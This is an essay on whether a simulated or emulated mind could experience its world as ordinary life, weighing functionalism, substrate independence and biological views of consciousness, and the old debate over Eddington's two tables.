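# Could a simulated mind experience its world as ordinary life?

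## The question and the argument

A simulated mind, if one is possible, would be a running computer program that copies the workings of a brain or a person. Nobody has built one. Philosophers and futurists have argued for decades about what its existence would be like. Some think it might be quite ordinary, and that a simulated person in a simulated world could sit at a table, eat lunch and talk to friends much as people do now. They argue that people are also processes in physical machinery, and that nobody notices the machinery while looking at a table.

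Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, includes a *Digital People FAQ* as a companion to his essay *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* (2021). In the FAQ, he imagines a detailed digital copy of a person that exchanges signals with a virtual body in a virtual world. The copy sends signals that put the body's hand on a virtual stove, and it receives signals like those a burning hand would send. It processes these and sends out more signals, which make the virtual mouth cry "Ow!" and the hand jerk away.

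The computer has to simulate a brain, a body and some surroundings. Karnofsky expects the brain to be the hard part, because neuroscientists know so little about what brains do. He thinks the body and surroundings could be fairly crude, as long as the person can talk, read and type. Karnofsky's digital people can be pure software, unlike the heroes of the film *The Matrix*, whose physical bodies lie in pods while a computer feeds their brains an imaginary city.

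People can agree about the signals a burn produces in a simulated mind and still disagree about whether it hurts. Karnofsky believes that a sufficiently detailed copy of a person would be conscious for the same reasons that people are, and he offers thought experiments in support. The economist Bryan Caplan raises the opposite possibility in Bet On It's *Is It Really Conscious?*, where he objects to Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a book about a future society of emulated people. Perhaps, he suggests, such machines would simulate thoughts and feelings perfectly but experience neither. An emulated person could then jerk its hand away from a flame and cry out without feeling any pain.

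### Some terms

*Experience*, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like for someone to see, feel or think something. The philosopher David Chalmers puts it more plainly in *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, an excerpt in Nautilus from his book *Reality+* (2022): "It feels like something to be you." Experience includes any pain felt, but not the cry of "Ow!", which is behaviour.

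A *simulation* of a person is, in the broadest sense, any computation that imitates one. Karnofsky introduces digital people with the example of the football player Jerry Rice, whom the video game Madden NFL 98 imitated crudely. He imagines later versions improving until the simulated Rice gives interviews, jokes with his virtual children and files his virtual taxes exactly as the real Rice would. Karnofsky writes that this simulation would have a mind that works just like Rice's.

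That step is too quick, because a program could behave like a person without working the way that person's brain does. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model an emulation only if it produces the same outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory trace or report that there is none. A *brain emulation* is therefore a simulation detailed enough to reproduce how a particular brain works, and so how its owner behaves. Karnofsky mostly means emulations too, since he thinks digital people will most likely come from scanned brains. The argument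 for an ordinary simulated life is about emulations, so it gives no reason to think a program has such a life if it has only learned to talk like someone.

The *substrate* of a process is the material in which it takes place, such as neurons or silicon chips. *Functionalism* is the view that a state counts as a particular kind of mental state because of what it does, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity may play this role. If silicon states played it in a Martian, the Martian would also be in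 pain.

The copy at the stove fits that account closely, so a functionalist of this sort must say it is in pain, if its inner states actually cause one another in the required way. *Computational functionalism* is the narrower view that performing the right computation is enough for experience. Someone could accept functionalism but reject the computational version, for instance because they think the relevant roles include some of the chemistry of living cells, which a program can describe but perhaps not carry out.

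### Living brains and programs

"Living in a simulation" can mean two very different things, which Barry Dainton, a philosopher at Liverpool, calls *hard* and *soft* simulations in *Innocence Lost* (2002). In a hard simulation, someone acts directly on the neural hardware that ordinarily produces experience. Implants might stimulate a person's sensory cortex, detect their intended movements, and move a virtual body to match. The person could experience flying a plane through narrow mountain passes while lying on a couch. In a soft simulation, such as Karnofsky's person at the stove, a computer program generates the stream of consciousness without a living brain. Chalmers draws nearly the same distinction in the Nautilus excerpt, between "biosims" such as Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, and "pure sims" such as his enemy Agent Smith, who exists only as software.

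A hard simulation involves experience on almost any theory of mind, because a brain is there to produce it. Dainton thinks that even dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, should grant this, and he points to dreams, in which the brain creates a detailed world unaided nearly every night. Soft simulations are conscious on some theories and not on others. Dainton doubts that they are conscious. He finds functionalism unpersuasive because it leaves out the felt quality of experience. If materialism is true and experience is some kind of physical property, he thinks the chance that silicon chips could replicate the relevant brain processes is probably quite remote.

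Dreams, headsets and brain implants are therefore evidence only about the surroundings. They can show how convincing a computed or invented world is to a living brain, but not whether a program could be convinced of anything.

The word "simulated" is also ambiguous, and some disagreements about simulated minds are partly disagreements about what it means. For Dainton, simulated experiences are real experiences produced in an unusual and controlled way, so a simulated pain hurts. When Caplan supposes that a machine simulates feelings, he means that it has none.

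### The argument

Put together from Karnofsky, Chalmers and others, the case for an ordinary simulated life runs as follows.

1. Physical processes in the brain produce a person's experience.
2. These processes do not show up in the experience as what they are. Someone who looks at a table sees a table, and sees no neurons firing.
3. What matters for experience is how the processes are organised, and not the material in which they take place.
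4. A computer could have that organisation, and could supply it with fitting input from a simulated world.
5. So a simulated person could live among tables and people as we do.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from physiology. Alcohol impairs thought, and brain damage can change a personality or permanently erase memories. Dainton remarks that no contemporary dualist would deny that sensory experience depends on neural activity. But this is a weaker claim than that neural activity produces experience. If the brain only influences something non-physical, a perfect copy of the brain's workings might not include it. Chalmers, however, has defended a form of dualism on which laws of nature tie experience to functional organisation. On that view, a simulation of your brain would have experiences just like yours, even though experience is not physical.

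Physics and physiology also bear on premise 2, since they study what tables and brains are made of. The other relevant work comes from philosophers who analyse how an everyday description and a physical one can be about the same object, and from psychologists who test what people can detect in their own minds. Karnofsky says that being made of neurons plays no role in his observations about his own experience. He also quotes a physicist friend, who thinks the substrate we already live on is "much weirder and more ephemeral" than anything we might upload people onto.

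This premise answers the objection that life inside a computer would have to feel like circuitry, or that we would surely notice if we were programs. It gives no reason to think that a mind could do without neurons. People never see their own retinas, but they still need retinas, or something that does the same job, to see.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, the claim that a mind can be conscious without neurons. No instrument measures experience directly, so the arguments rely on thought experiments and theories of consciousness. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, calls the idea substrate-independence and takes it "as a given", though he concedes that it is not entirely uncontroversial. He needs only a modest version of it, that a computer replicating the brain's computations in fine enough detail, say neuron by neuron, would in fact be conscious. This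 does not have to be a necessary truth about minds.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts even that, and does not expect experience like ours to exist in a variety of non-biological forms (Godfrey-Smith 2023). *Duplicating the Brain* summarises other critics of computational functionalism as holding that an artificial system would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, not just simulate them. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, sides with functionalism but allows that biological views are "serious possibilities". He thinks the real disagreement is about how much of the detail matters. That seems right for at least part of the dispute. Robert Long, in Experience Machines' *Digital people*, reads Godfrey-Smith as a fine-grained functionalist who would accept a non-biological material that did everything neurons do, but who thinks the usual candidates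 will not do it.

The premise also has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the right organisation guarantees some experience, but the material may affect what that experience is like. A simulated person would then feel something at the stove, but perhaps nothing we would recognise as a burn. The conclusion that a simulated person could live "as we do" requires the strong reading, on which the same organisation guarantees the same kind of experience.

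Premise 4 is partly a matter for the theory of computation. A physical system *implements* a computation when it actually carries it out. Philosophers disagree over whether a computer running a brain emulation has the brain's organisation or only represents it. Godfrey-Smith suggests that it only represents it. Chalmers replies that the computer's parts really affect one another, in patterns that match those among the neurons at some level of abstraction.

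They have also argued about precision. In *Reality+*, Chalmers asked readers to suppose a simulation that captures every neuron perfectly, and Godfrey-Smith asked how exact the timing would have to be. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy. Any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later than it did, and the behaviour would still have been human, so a humanlike simulation does not have to be perfect. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) replies that he was criticising perfect simulation because Chalmers had used it as a premise in arguing that the substrate does not matter. He has a point about the earlier argument, but the appeal to noise still looks like a good reason to think that an emulation need not be perfect.

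The remaining evidence on premise 4 comes from neuroscience and engineering. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that human-scale work is at the proof-of-concept stage, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting, and noted open questions about its feasibility and usefulness. None of this refutes the premise, which is about what a computer could do in principle.

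Sensory input may be the easier part of the simulation to supply. Bostrom argues that a simulated world needs only enough detail to keep its inhabitants from noticing irregularities. The program could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, compress the distant stars, and fill in what a microscope shows when somebody looks. The body raises a subtler problem. Godfrey-Smith suggests that hot showers and skateboard crashes might be hard to simulate for a living brain through a cable, perhaps because the brain has to be warm or shaken. Chalmers points out that this difficulty disappears for pure software, since the programmers can simulate a warm brain in a hot shower.

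In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky imagines a simulated mind that experiences its world as ordinary life. Alice, whose brain has been sliced up and scanned, tells a friend over Zoom that she woke on a beautiful mountainside with her back pain gone. When the friend says it must be a fake mountainside, Alice replies, "No? It's like other mountainsides I've been to," and describes going into town, getting some food and meeting people.

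Alice also needs the right type of simulation if she is to live among people with minds. Dainton distinguishes *communal* simulations, which several conscious subjects share, from *individual* ones, in which only one person has a mind. He also distinguishes *active* subjects, whose choices come from their own psychology, from *passive* ones, whose experiences and decisions are all programmed in advance. Only an active subject in a communal simulation would have a social life like ours.

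### Three questions

Alice's story is persuasive partly because it answers several questions at once. Her friend asks whether she has experiences or is just a talking robot, and she says that she seems to be the same as she was. But an emulation of Alice would say this whether or not it had experiences. Karnofsky accepts this point in the Cold Takes FAQ, where he writes that if digital people turned out not to be conscious, they would still believe they were, because they would be simulations of people who believe it. So her answer cannot settle the first question, *whether a simulated mind would have any experience at all*.

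If a simulated mind would have experiences, a second question is *whether they would be like ordinary life*. They might be dim, patchy, or strange in ways we have no words for. Long discusses a well-known thought experiment in which chips replace a brain's neurons one at a time, and notes that success would show that the resulting system is conscious but would leave open whether its experience has the same character as before.

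A third question is *whether the simulated person's beliefs about the world would be true*. Alice calls her mountainside a mountainside, and her friend thinks she is wrong. Chalmers would agree with Alice, since his simulation realism holds that if we live in a simulation, the objects around us are still real. This question is independent of the other two. The pilot on Dainton's couch has vivid, ordinary experience, but if the implants have also supplied false memories of a flying career, some of the pilot's beliefs are false. Alice knows that a computer runs her world and still enjoys the view. Chalmers also asks whether life in a simulation could be as good as life outside one, which depends on what people ought to value as well as on what they would feel and know.

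### Possibility and likelihood

The argument does not depend on how likely it is that we are simulated. Bostrom addressed that likelihood and concluded that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can run detailed simulations of its ancestors, civilisations that could run them almost never do, or we are almost certainly living in one. His reasoning assumes substrate-independence, so it cannot be evidence for it. Dainton observes that someone who thinks programs have no experience can expect our descendants to run huge numbers of ancestor simulations and still deny being in one, because the simulated people would not be conscious and we are.

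Several objections to Bostrom don't bear on this question because they concern only how common simulated people are. Godfrey-Smith argues that keeping living brains in a simulation would be expensive, and he doubts that anybody would do it for science or for fun, which suggests that simulated people are rare. Chalmers shows how such considerations combine. If there is a 10 per cent chance that conscious humanlike simulations are possible, and a 10 per cent chance that somebody makes a great many of them, then there is a 1 per cent chance that most humanlike beings are simulated. The simulators' motives and budgets affect that figure, but not whether a simulated person would feel pain on touching a hot stove.

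## In what sense a person is a process in physical machinery

The idea that people are machines is much older than computers. Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, defended it in *L'homme machine*. According to Thomson's *Note on the text*, Elie Luzac published the book anonymously in Leiden in late 1747 and dated it 1748.

In *Man a Machine*, La Mettrie describes the human body as a machine that winds its own springs. He argues, mostly from medical anecdotes, that the states of the soul always correspond to those of the body. Opium makes a miserable man happy, a soldier still feels the arm he has lost, and a Swiss bailiff who was an indulgent judge when he fasted might send innocent and guilty alike to the gallows after a large dinner. Some of La Mettrie's claims are silly, such as that the English are savage because they eat their meat rare, but one of his remarks still matters.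 He says that asking whether matter can think, if we consider it only as matter, is like asking whether matter can tell the time. Brass can tell the time only when it is shaped into a clock.

Descartes had held that animals are machines without consciousness. In *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley agreed that they are machines but treated them as conscious. He compared an animal's consciousness to the steam-whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work but has no influence on its machinery. He then extended this to people, arguing that what we call volition does not cause our actions but only reflects the brain state that does. In November 1874, The Spectator quoted him as allowing that we still have free will, in the sense that we can often do as we like.

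Huxley also pointed out that his view is compatible with souls. If an animal has a soul, he wrote, it is related to the body as the bell of a clock is to the clockwork, and consciousness is the sound the bell makes when struck. So a person's behaviour could follow entirely from the body's mechanisms even if the person were more than a body.

### Simple parts interacting simply

Robin Hanson, who studied physics before he became an economist, wants to rule out anything like that bell. He starts from the claim that everything physicists know of is well described as many simple parts interacting in simple ways. Each part has a location and a few bits of internal state, and it interacts directly with only a few neighbours. A logic unit in a computer chip, for example, typically has two inputs, one output and at most one bit of memory. So anything complex must have many parts, and anything able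 to manage complicated relationships must do so through many small interactions over time.

Hanson argues that what physicists still don't understand has almost nothing to do with ordinary events on Earth. Physicists know what parts make up people and their surroundings, what states those parts can have and how they interact. Brains are part of that ordinary world, just as rivers and laptops are.

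Many people reply that they must be more than physical parts, because they feel and physical parts cannot. Hanson asks whether this extra ingredient is usually what causes people to say that they feel. If it is, it must act on the brain strongly and reliably, and he finds it unbelievable that physicists would have missed it. If it isn't, people say that they feel for reasons unrelated to their feelings, and would say so even if they had none. Hanson thinks it would be too remarkable a coincidence for them to be right, so he concludes that the extra ingredient does not exist.

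The physicist Sean Carroll has a similar view in *Big Picture Part Five*, a post about his book *The Big Picture*. He thinks we understand the underlying physical laws so well that we should be extremely reluctant to change them to account for consciousness. He expects "experience" to be a useful way of talking about large collections of matter, as "temperature" and "pressure" are.

Hanson's argument works well against a soul that exerts forces on neurons. Nobody has measured every force inside a living brain, but the brain contains the same kinds of particles that physicists have tested everywhere else, and a force that appeared only in brains would be very strange. His argument is weaker against Huxley, who thought that feelings have no physical effects. On Huxley's view, the same brain process could cause both a feeling and the report of it, just as the same boiler drives the wheels and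 blows the whistle, so their agreement need not be the coincidence that Hanson describes. It would still be odd that we would talk about our feelings in exactly the same way if we had none, and I think that is a serious problem for Huxley's view.

### Brain damage, stimulation and anaesthesia

Physiology shows how closely experience depends on what the brain is doing. Huxley describes a French ex-sergeant, a patient of a Dr Mesnet, who had been wounded in the head in war. Every fifteen to thirty days the man entered an abnormal state that lasted fifteen to thirty hours. He still walked, ate, smoked and dressed himself, but he showed no sign of pain when he was stuck with pins or given strong electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. During one attack he sat down to write a letter on a stack of ten sheets, and someone kept pulling away the top sheet as he wrote. He kept writing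 and signed the fifth sheet, which was otherwise blank. Then he appeared to read the letter over, and made corrections on the blank page where the missing words would have been.

Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether the man was conscious during these attacks, so the case is better evidence about behaviour than about experience. Patients who can describe what has changed tell us more about experience. For example, damage to part of the visual cortex can remove colour from a person's vision even though their eyes still work, and they report seeing only shades of grey.

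Electrical stimulation allows a more direct test, because a surgeon can switch the current on and off and ask the patient what happens. From the 1930s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied weak currents to the brains of epilepsy patients who were awake during surgery. Depending on the spot he stimulated, they reported tingling, flashes of light or, in a few cases, music and scenes that seemed to come from their past. In the 1990s the surgeon Itzhak Fried and his colleagues stimulated a small area of a sixteen-year-old girl's frontal lobe and made her laugh. She also felt amused, and she said the cause was whatever was in front of her, such as a picture of a horse or the people in the room.

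Anaesthesia is good evidence for calling a person's experience a process. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, strengthens the effect of a chemical that some neurons use to quieten others. An injection usually makes a patient unresponsive within about a minute, and the patient wakes as the drug wears off. The neurons are there throughout, so experience seems to depend on their activity, not just their presence. However, unresponsive patients are sometimes conscious. When anaesthetists have used a cuff to keep muscle relaxants out of one forearm, some patients who looked unconscious have squeezed a hand on request.

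The physiological evidence shows that experience depends on the brain, but not that experience is brain activity. Someone could argue that the brain receives the mind as a radio receives music, so damage distorts experience even though its source is elsewhere. The physiological evidence alone cannot exclude this, but Hanson's physics makes it much less plausible, since a signal from outside would have to affect the brain and nobody has found one.

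Identity is harder to establish. A reader of Carroll's post objects that if a feeling and a brain state are the same thing, they must share all their properties, but a feeling is private and has a felt quality, while other people can observe a brain state. In *Beware Concept Intuitions*, Hanson replies to arguments of this kind that "mind" and "matter" may seem to be separate categories only because our ancestors found it useful to think about them separately, and that some things could be both. This is a fair reason not to rule out identity, but it doesn't establish it. More electrode experiments are unlikely to settle the question either, because a dualist who accepts that experience depends on the brain will predict the same results.

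### Dualists and panpsychists

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of dualism that respond to this evidence differently. A substance dualist, such as Descartes, believes in a non-physical mind that steers the body, and so has to explain how the two interact. Hanson's argument weakens this view most. A property dualist believes there is only one kind of stuff, which has both physical and mental properties. On this view, basic laws of nature connect the two kinds of properties, so when a brain is in a certain physical state, a certain experience occurs.

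A property dualist of this sort can accept everything Hanson says about how the parts of the brain move. But while a physicalist thinks that any world physically identical to ours must contain the same experiences, the property dualist thinks that such a world might contain none if the laws connecting physical facts to experience were different.

A dualist like Chalmers can expect simulated people to have experiences, while a physicalist who thinks experience needs a particular kind of tissue can deny that any computer would have them. So the argument for an ordinary simulated life depends on a reliable connection between experience and something a computer could reproduce, not on physicalism.

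Panpsychists think that experience, or something like it, is present in all matter. Some argue that physics describes what particles do but not what they are in themselves, and suggest that this inner nature is experiential. This view largely escapes Hanson's dilemma because it adds no new force that physicists could have missed. Hanson comes close to this view in *Philosophy Kills*, where he tells Caplan that the fact that he feels "just tells you that stuff feels".

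It is hard to explain how countless tiny experiences could combine into one person's view of a table. Panpsychists do not think a rock has a rich mental life, so they usually say that particles need the right organisation to form a mind. On this view, a computer is made of the same experiential stuff as a brain, but we still don't know whether it has that organisation.

Chandaria and colleagues argue that researchers can set most of these disputes aside and ask which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. They assume that organisation and experience have a lawlike connection that investigation could discover. They exclude views like Huxley's because experiences with no effects would leave no evidence of that connection. They say this is a choice of method and does not show that such views are false.

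### Four meanings of "machine"

Someone who says that a person is a machine could mean any of these things:

- A person consists only of physical parts.
- A person is a mechanism whose behaviour follows from its parts and their interactions.
- A person, or a person's brain, is a system that computes.
- A person is software that could move to other hardware.

Hanson's physics mainly supports the claims about parts and mechanism, but even these can be true independently of each other. Huxley's automaton with a soul behaves as a mechanism but has a non-physical part. Conversely, some believers in strong emergence think that brains contain only physical stuff, but that sufficiently complex brains acquire causal powers that nobody could derive from the parts.

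People sometimes use the *Church–Turing thesis* to argue that if the mind is physical, it is also computational. The thesis is that a Turing machine, an idealised simple computer, can compute anything that a person could work out by following a systematic procedure. That leaves open whether brains work by following such procedures. Chandaria and colleagues explain that the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini calls it the "Church-Turing fallacy" to infer from the thesis that the mind is a computational system. A stronger, physical version of the thesis is that a Turing machine could simulate any physical system as accurately as we like. If that is true, a computer could simulate a brain, but it could also simulate a hurricane, and few people would conclude that hurricanes are computers. People also disagree about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation.

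Chandaria and colleagues list three claims that this argument for substrate independence requires. The brain's relevant activity must be computable in principle, a computer that we could physically build must be able to simulate it, and the simulation must preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on.

Most researchers accept that the brain is computable in principle. Roger Penrose is a well-known exception. He thinks consciousness depends on non-computable physics, and he and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it involves quantum states in tiny structures inside neurons. Max Tegmark calculated that such states would last only 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while neural processes take 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds. Hameroff and others dispute the calculation. If Tegmark is right, his result weakens one objection to computability, but it doesn't show that a simulation would preserve conscious experience.

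Even if a person consists only of physical parts, it does not follow that a person is software that could run on a laptop. The same inference fails for a kidney, which consists only of physical parts and does what it does because of how they interact. A programmer could in principle simulate a kidney in any amount of detail, and dialysis machines show that other materials can do some of its work. But a kidney simulated on a laptop will not clean anybody's blood.

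A simulated kidney doesn't filter blood, but a laptop running a calculator's adding program really adds. If having an experience is more like adding than like filtering blood, a simulated person could have experiences. Either possibility is compatible with people consisting of physical parts.

More premises might fill the gap. A commenter on Econlib (2012) reconstructs Hanson's reasoning roughly as follows: the brain only processes information, the mind is the information in the brain at a given moment, and information does not depend on its substrate, so another device could take over the mind. This is at least an argument about software. But the first premise does not follow from physics. Brains also burn glucose, produce heat and release hormones, any of which might matter to experience. It also seems wrong to identify the mind with information at a moment, because that information could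 be stored on an unused disk, where presumably nobody would be feeling anything.

In *Philosophy Kills*, Hanson says that people are made out of the signals their brain cells send each other. He points out that the body constantly replaces its atoms and that people usually don't notice, even when the new atoms are unusual isotopes. He asks why anyone should care if their parts were replaced by new ones that sent each other the same signals. "You never feel your parts," he tells Caplan. Caplan, who trusts introspection more than Hanson does, replied on Econlib (2009) that they disagree about priors, not scientific literacy.

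Replacing atoms is not a very good guide to replacing neurons with chips. A new carbon atom does practically everything the old one did, but a chip that copies a neuron's signals may do only a small part of what the neuron does. *Does neural computation feel like something?* makes the related point that two substrates can compute in similar ways under a narrow range of conditions and behave quite differently outside it. A fever or a dose of propofol would change how a neuron fires, but the chip would keep working as before unless its designers had copied those responses too. The more of these responses they copied, the more convincing Hanson's replacement would be, but the case would then rest on copying much of the neuron's biology as well as its signals.

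### Computation that depends on its tissue

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think that the brain computes but that its computation is not software, a view they call *biological computationalism*. They describe three features of the brain's computation in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (Research in Estonia, 2026).

Milinkovic and Aru describe the brain's computation as hybrid, because separate events such as the firing of a neuron take place within continuously changing voltages and chemical gradients, and each affects the other. They also call it scale-inseparable. Engineers design computers so that a program can ignore most of what happens inside a transistor, but in a brain, ion channels, branches of neurons, circuits and whole-brain activity all influence one another, so changing the hardware changes the computation. Finally, it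 is metabolically grounded: the brain's limited energy supply shapes how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable. Milinkovic and Aru sum this up by saying that "the algorithm is the substrate". They think consciousness may require machines that compute in this biological style, but they don't think those machines have to be carbon-based.

Johannes Kleiner reaches a similar conclusion more formally in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024). He argues that, given one further assumption, if consciousness is a computation, it cannot be a Turing computation and nobody can program it. It would have to be what Geoffrey Hinton calls *mortal computation*, which is inseparable from the particular hardware it runs on and so dies with it.

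Biological computationalism could be a problem for brain emulation in two ways. It may mean that an emulation has to include much more than the firing of neurons, such as electric fields and energy use. This is plausible and would make emulation harder, but a sufficiently detailed program might still succeed. Or it may mean that no conventional digital computer could have the relevant experiences, however detailed its program. This is a much stronger claim, and the three features do not establish it on their own. A digital program can approximate continuous change very closely and can represent processes at several scales that affect one another.

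*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) raises much the same worry. Milinkovic and Aru link their three features to the unity and coherence of experience, but they have not fully shown that consciousness consists in them. The features might just be how biology happens to produce consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) adds that people who think the substrate matters have to say what it does for consciousness. If another medium could do the same, the difference in material would not be decisive.

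The philosopher Ned Block, whose proposal Chandaria and colleagues discuss, suggests that consciousness may depend on the electrochemical mechanism by which neurons release chemicals to one another, as well as on the mechanism's functions. The animals that are strong candidates for consciousness have electrochemical nervous systems. Comb jellies, which may have been the first animals, are not strong candidates, and their nervous system is almost entirely electrical at one or more stages of life. This is suggestive, but comb jellies differ from mammals in many other ways, and we have no independent test of whether they feel anything.

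Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) connects consciousness with metabolism and with agency, meaning that something is really at stake for the system. An emulation could include a simulated metabolism, so that the simulated person would weaken and die without simulated food, but the computer would keep running as long as it had electricity. A functionalist can say that simulated hunger plays the same role in the simulated person's life as hunger does in ours. On these biological views, though, it may matter that nothing in the machine is actually struggling to stay alive.

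## Everyday and physical descriptions of the same object

An engineer who looked for the table in a simulated dining room would find only numbers in a memory chip. People who expect simulated life to be ordinary reply that our own tables are just as strange underneath. They are made of particles or fields that nobody notices at lunch, and they still hold up the plates. The strength of this reply depends on how an everyday description of an object relates to a physical description of it, which philosophers were debating long before anyone proposed to simulate a person.

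### Eddington's two tables

The best-known form of the problem comes from *The nature of the physical world* (Eddington, 1928). Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer, opened the book by saying that he had drawn up his chairs to two tables. He had known one since childhood, and it was coloured, fairly permanent and, above all, substantial. The other was his "scientific table", which was mostly emptiness with a few electric charges rushing about in it.

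Eddington's everyday table and his scientific table are equally good to write on. He pictured the charges in the scientific table striking the underside of his paper and keeping it up like a shuttlecock. If he leaned on that table, the chance of his elbow going through was far too small to worry about.

Physicists discovered fairly recently that solid matter is mostly empty. They had long known that a gas is mostly gaps, but they thought that the atoms of a solid were packed tightly together and that each atom was filled throughout. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford showed that an atom's positive charge sits in a tiny nucleus.

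It is easy to work out how little of an atom the nucleus fills. Carbon, the main ingredient of wood by weight, has atoms with a radius of about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres and nuclei with a radius of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, so the atom is about 26,000 times as wide as its nucleus. Volume goes up with the cube of the width, so the nucleus fills about

(2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ ÷ 7 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁴

of the atom, or one part in 17 trillion. If the nucleus were a grain of sand one millimetre wide, the atom would be a ball 26 metres wide. This agrees with Eddington's own figure of less than a billionth, since by a billion he meant a million million. He added that if we took all the unfilled space out of a man's body, we would be left with a speck just visible through a magnifying glass.

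Calling the rest of the atom "empty" is slightly misleading, because in quantum mechanics an electron's wave function spreads through the whole atom, and the electron is not a tiny ball with a definite position at every moment. But modern physics still does not describe a table as the continuous brown stuff it seems to consist of.

Eddington thought physics had shown that only the scientific table was "really there", but that physicists would never get rid of the familiar one. He accepted that the two must somehow be the same table, but said it was not a physicist's job to explain how. He left that to "the alchemist Mind", which turns scattered specks into a solid thing and their agitation into the warmth of summer.

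### Stebbing on the word "solid"

Susan Stebbing, a philosopher at Bedford College in London, attacked Eddington's account of physical objects in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937). She objected especially to a passage in which he describes stepping through a doorway onto a plank. He says the plank has no solidity and that stepping on it is like stepping on a swarm of flies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Susan Stebbing* (2017), she answered that "solid" just means having the sort of properties that planks have. A plank with no solidity would then be a contradiction, so no experiment could reveal one.

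This fits the way people learn the word. A child learns "solid" from floors and tables, and uses it to distinguish them from soup and smoke. Physicists then find out what these solid things are like inside. Stebbing described entering a room, noticing a bowl of roses, stumbling against a heavy table and bruising her leg on its hard edge. She didn't mention atoms, and nothing in atomic physics gives her a reason to retract any of her description.

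"Empty" also has more than one use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy* contrasts a physicist's vacuum with a room that has no objects in it. A tenant who says a flat is empty is not wrong just because it contains air.

Janssen-Lauret (2023) points out that Stebbing accepted that a solid table is mostly empty space at the subatomic level, and that she thought philosophers must fit their analyses around such findings. But Stebbing rejected the idea of a second table. She called it absurd to ask how the two tables are related, because anyone who asks this assumes that there are two.

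Eddington answered Stebbing in November 1938 at the Moral Sciences Club in Cambridge, apparently in her absence. Peter West's *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist* reproduces the minutes. Stebbing had written that physicists have never been concerned with chairs, and Eddington replied that London's transport board had consulted physicists about improving its bus seats. But by then he had also come to prefer talking about two "stories" rather than two worlds. This gives Stebbing much of what she wanted, since two stories can be about the same chair.

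A weakness in her argument is that examples don't completely fix what a word means. People called whales fish for centuries, but biologists still discovered that they aren't. Rutherford showed that tables are not solid if ordinary speakers use "solid" to mean that matter fills a thing without any gaps, but not if they mean that it keeps its shape and stops a hand. People are no less satisfied with their tables after reading about Rutherford, which suggests that they care mainly about shape and resistance.

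### Sellars's two images

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars did not think that attention to words could settle the matter. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), he compared two whole ways of seeing the world, which he called the *manifest image* and the *scientific image*.

The manifest image is the world of people, thoughts and coloured objects, as sophisticated common sense understands it. It includes a good deal of science, such as the observation that litmus paper turns red in acid. The scientific image begins when theorists explain such observations by means of things nobody can perceive, such as molecules that absorb some kinds of light and not others. In the scientific image, a person is a swirl of particles, forces and fields.

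Sellars considers three ways a table could be related to its particles. The table might be the particles, as a forest is its trees. Or perhaps only the table really exists, and talk of particles is a tool for dealing with tables. Or perhaps only the particles really exist, and the table is how they appear to human minds. Sellars prefers this last view and defends it with the example of a pink ice cube.

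Sellars compares a pink ice cube with a ladder. A ladder can be made of parts that aren't ladders, because being a ladder is just having pieces with certain shapes in certain positions. Pinkness doesn't seem to work this way. Every region of the cube looks pink, however small. Particles have no colour, and it is hard to see how any arrangement of them could make up an expanse of pink. Sellars relies on the principle that every property of a system consists of the properties of its parts and the relations between them, which he admits he doesn't defend in the essay.

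Sellars asks whether to accept the everyday framework as an account of what exists. Objecting that we already know there are coloured tables, he answers, takes that framework for granted. He can also explain why the framework works so well in daily life. Tables as we perceive them share enough structure with the corresponding systems of particles for us to find our way about, just as a driver can still get home using a map printed in the wrong colours.

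Solidity, in the sense of keeping a shape and stopping a hand, seems to be like being a ladder, not like being pink. A thing is solid in this sense just because its parts hold together and push back. So even if Sellars is right about colour, Stebbing can still say that the table is solid.

### Whether there are any tables

Some later philosophers go further and say that tables do not exist. These *eliminativists* grant that there are particles *arranged tablewise*, but deny that the particles make up any further object. Trenton Merricks argues that such an object would cause nothing that its particles don't already cause. When a baseball breaks a window, for example, its atoms acting together are enough to break it.

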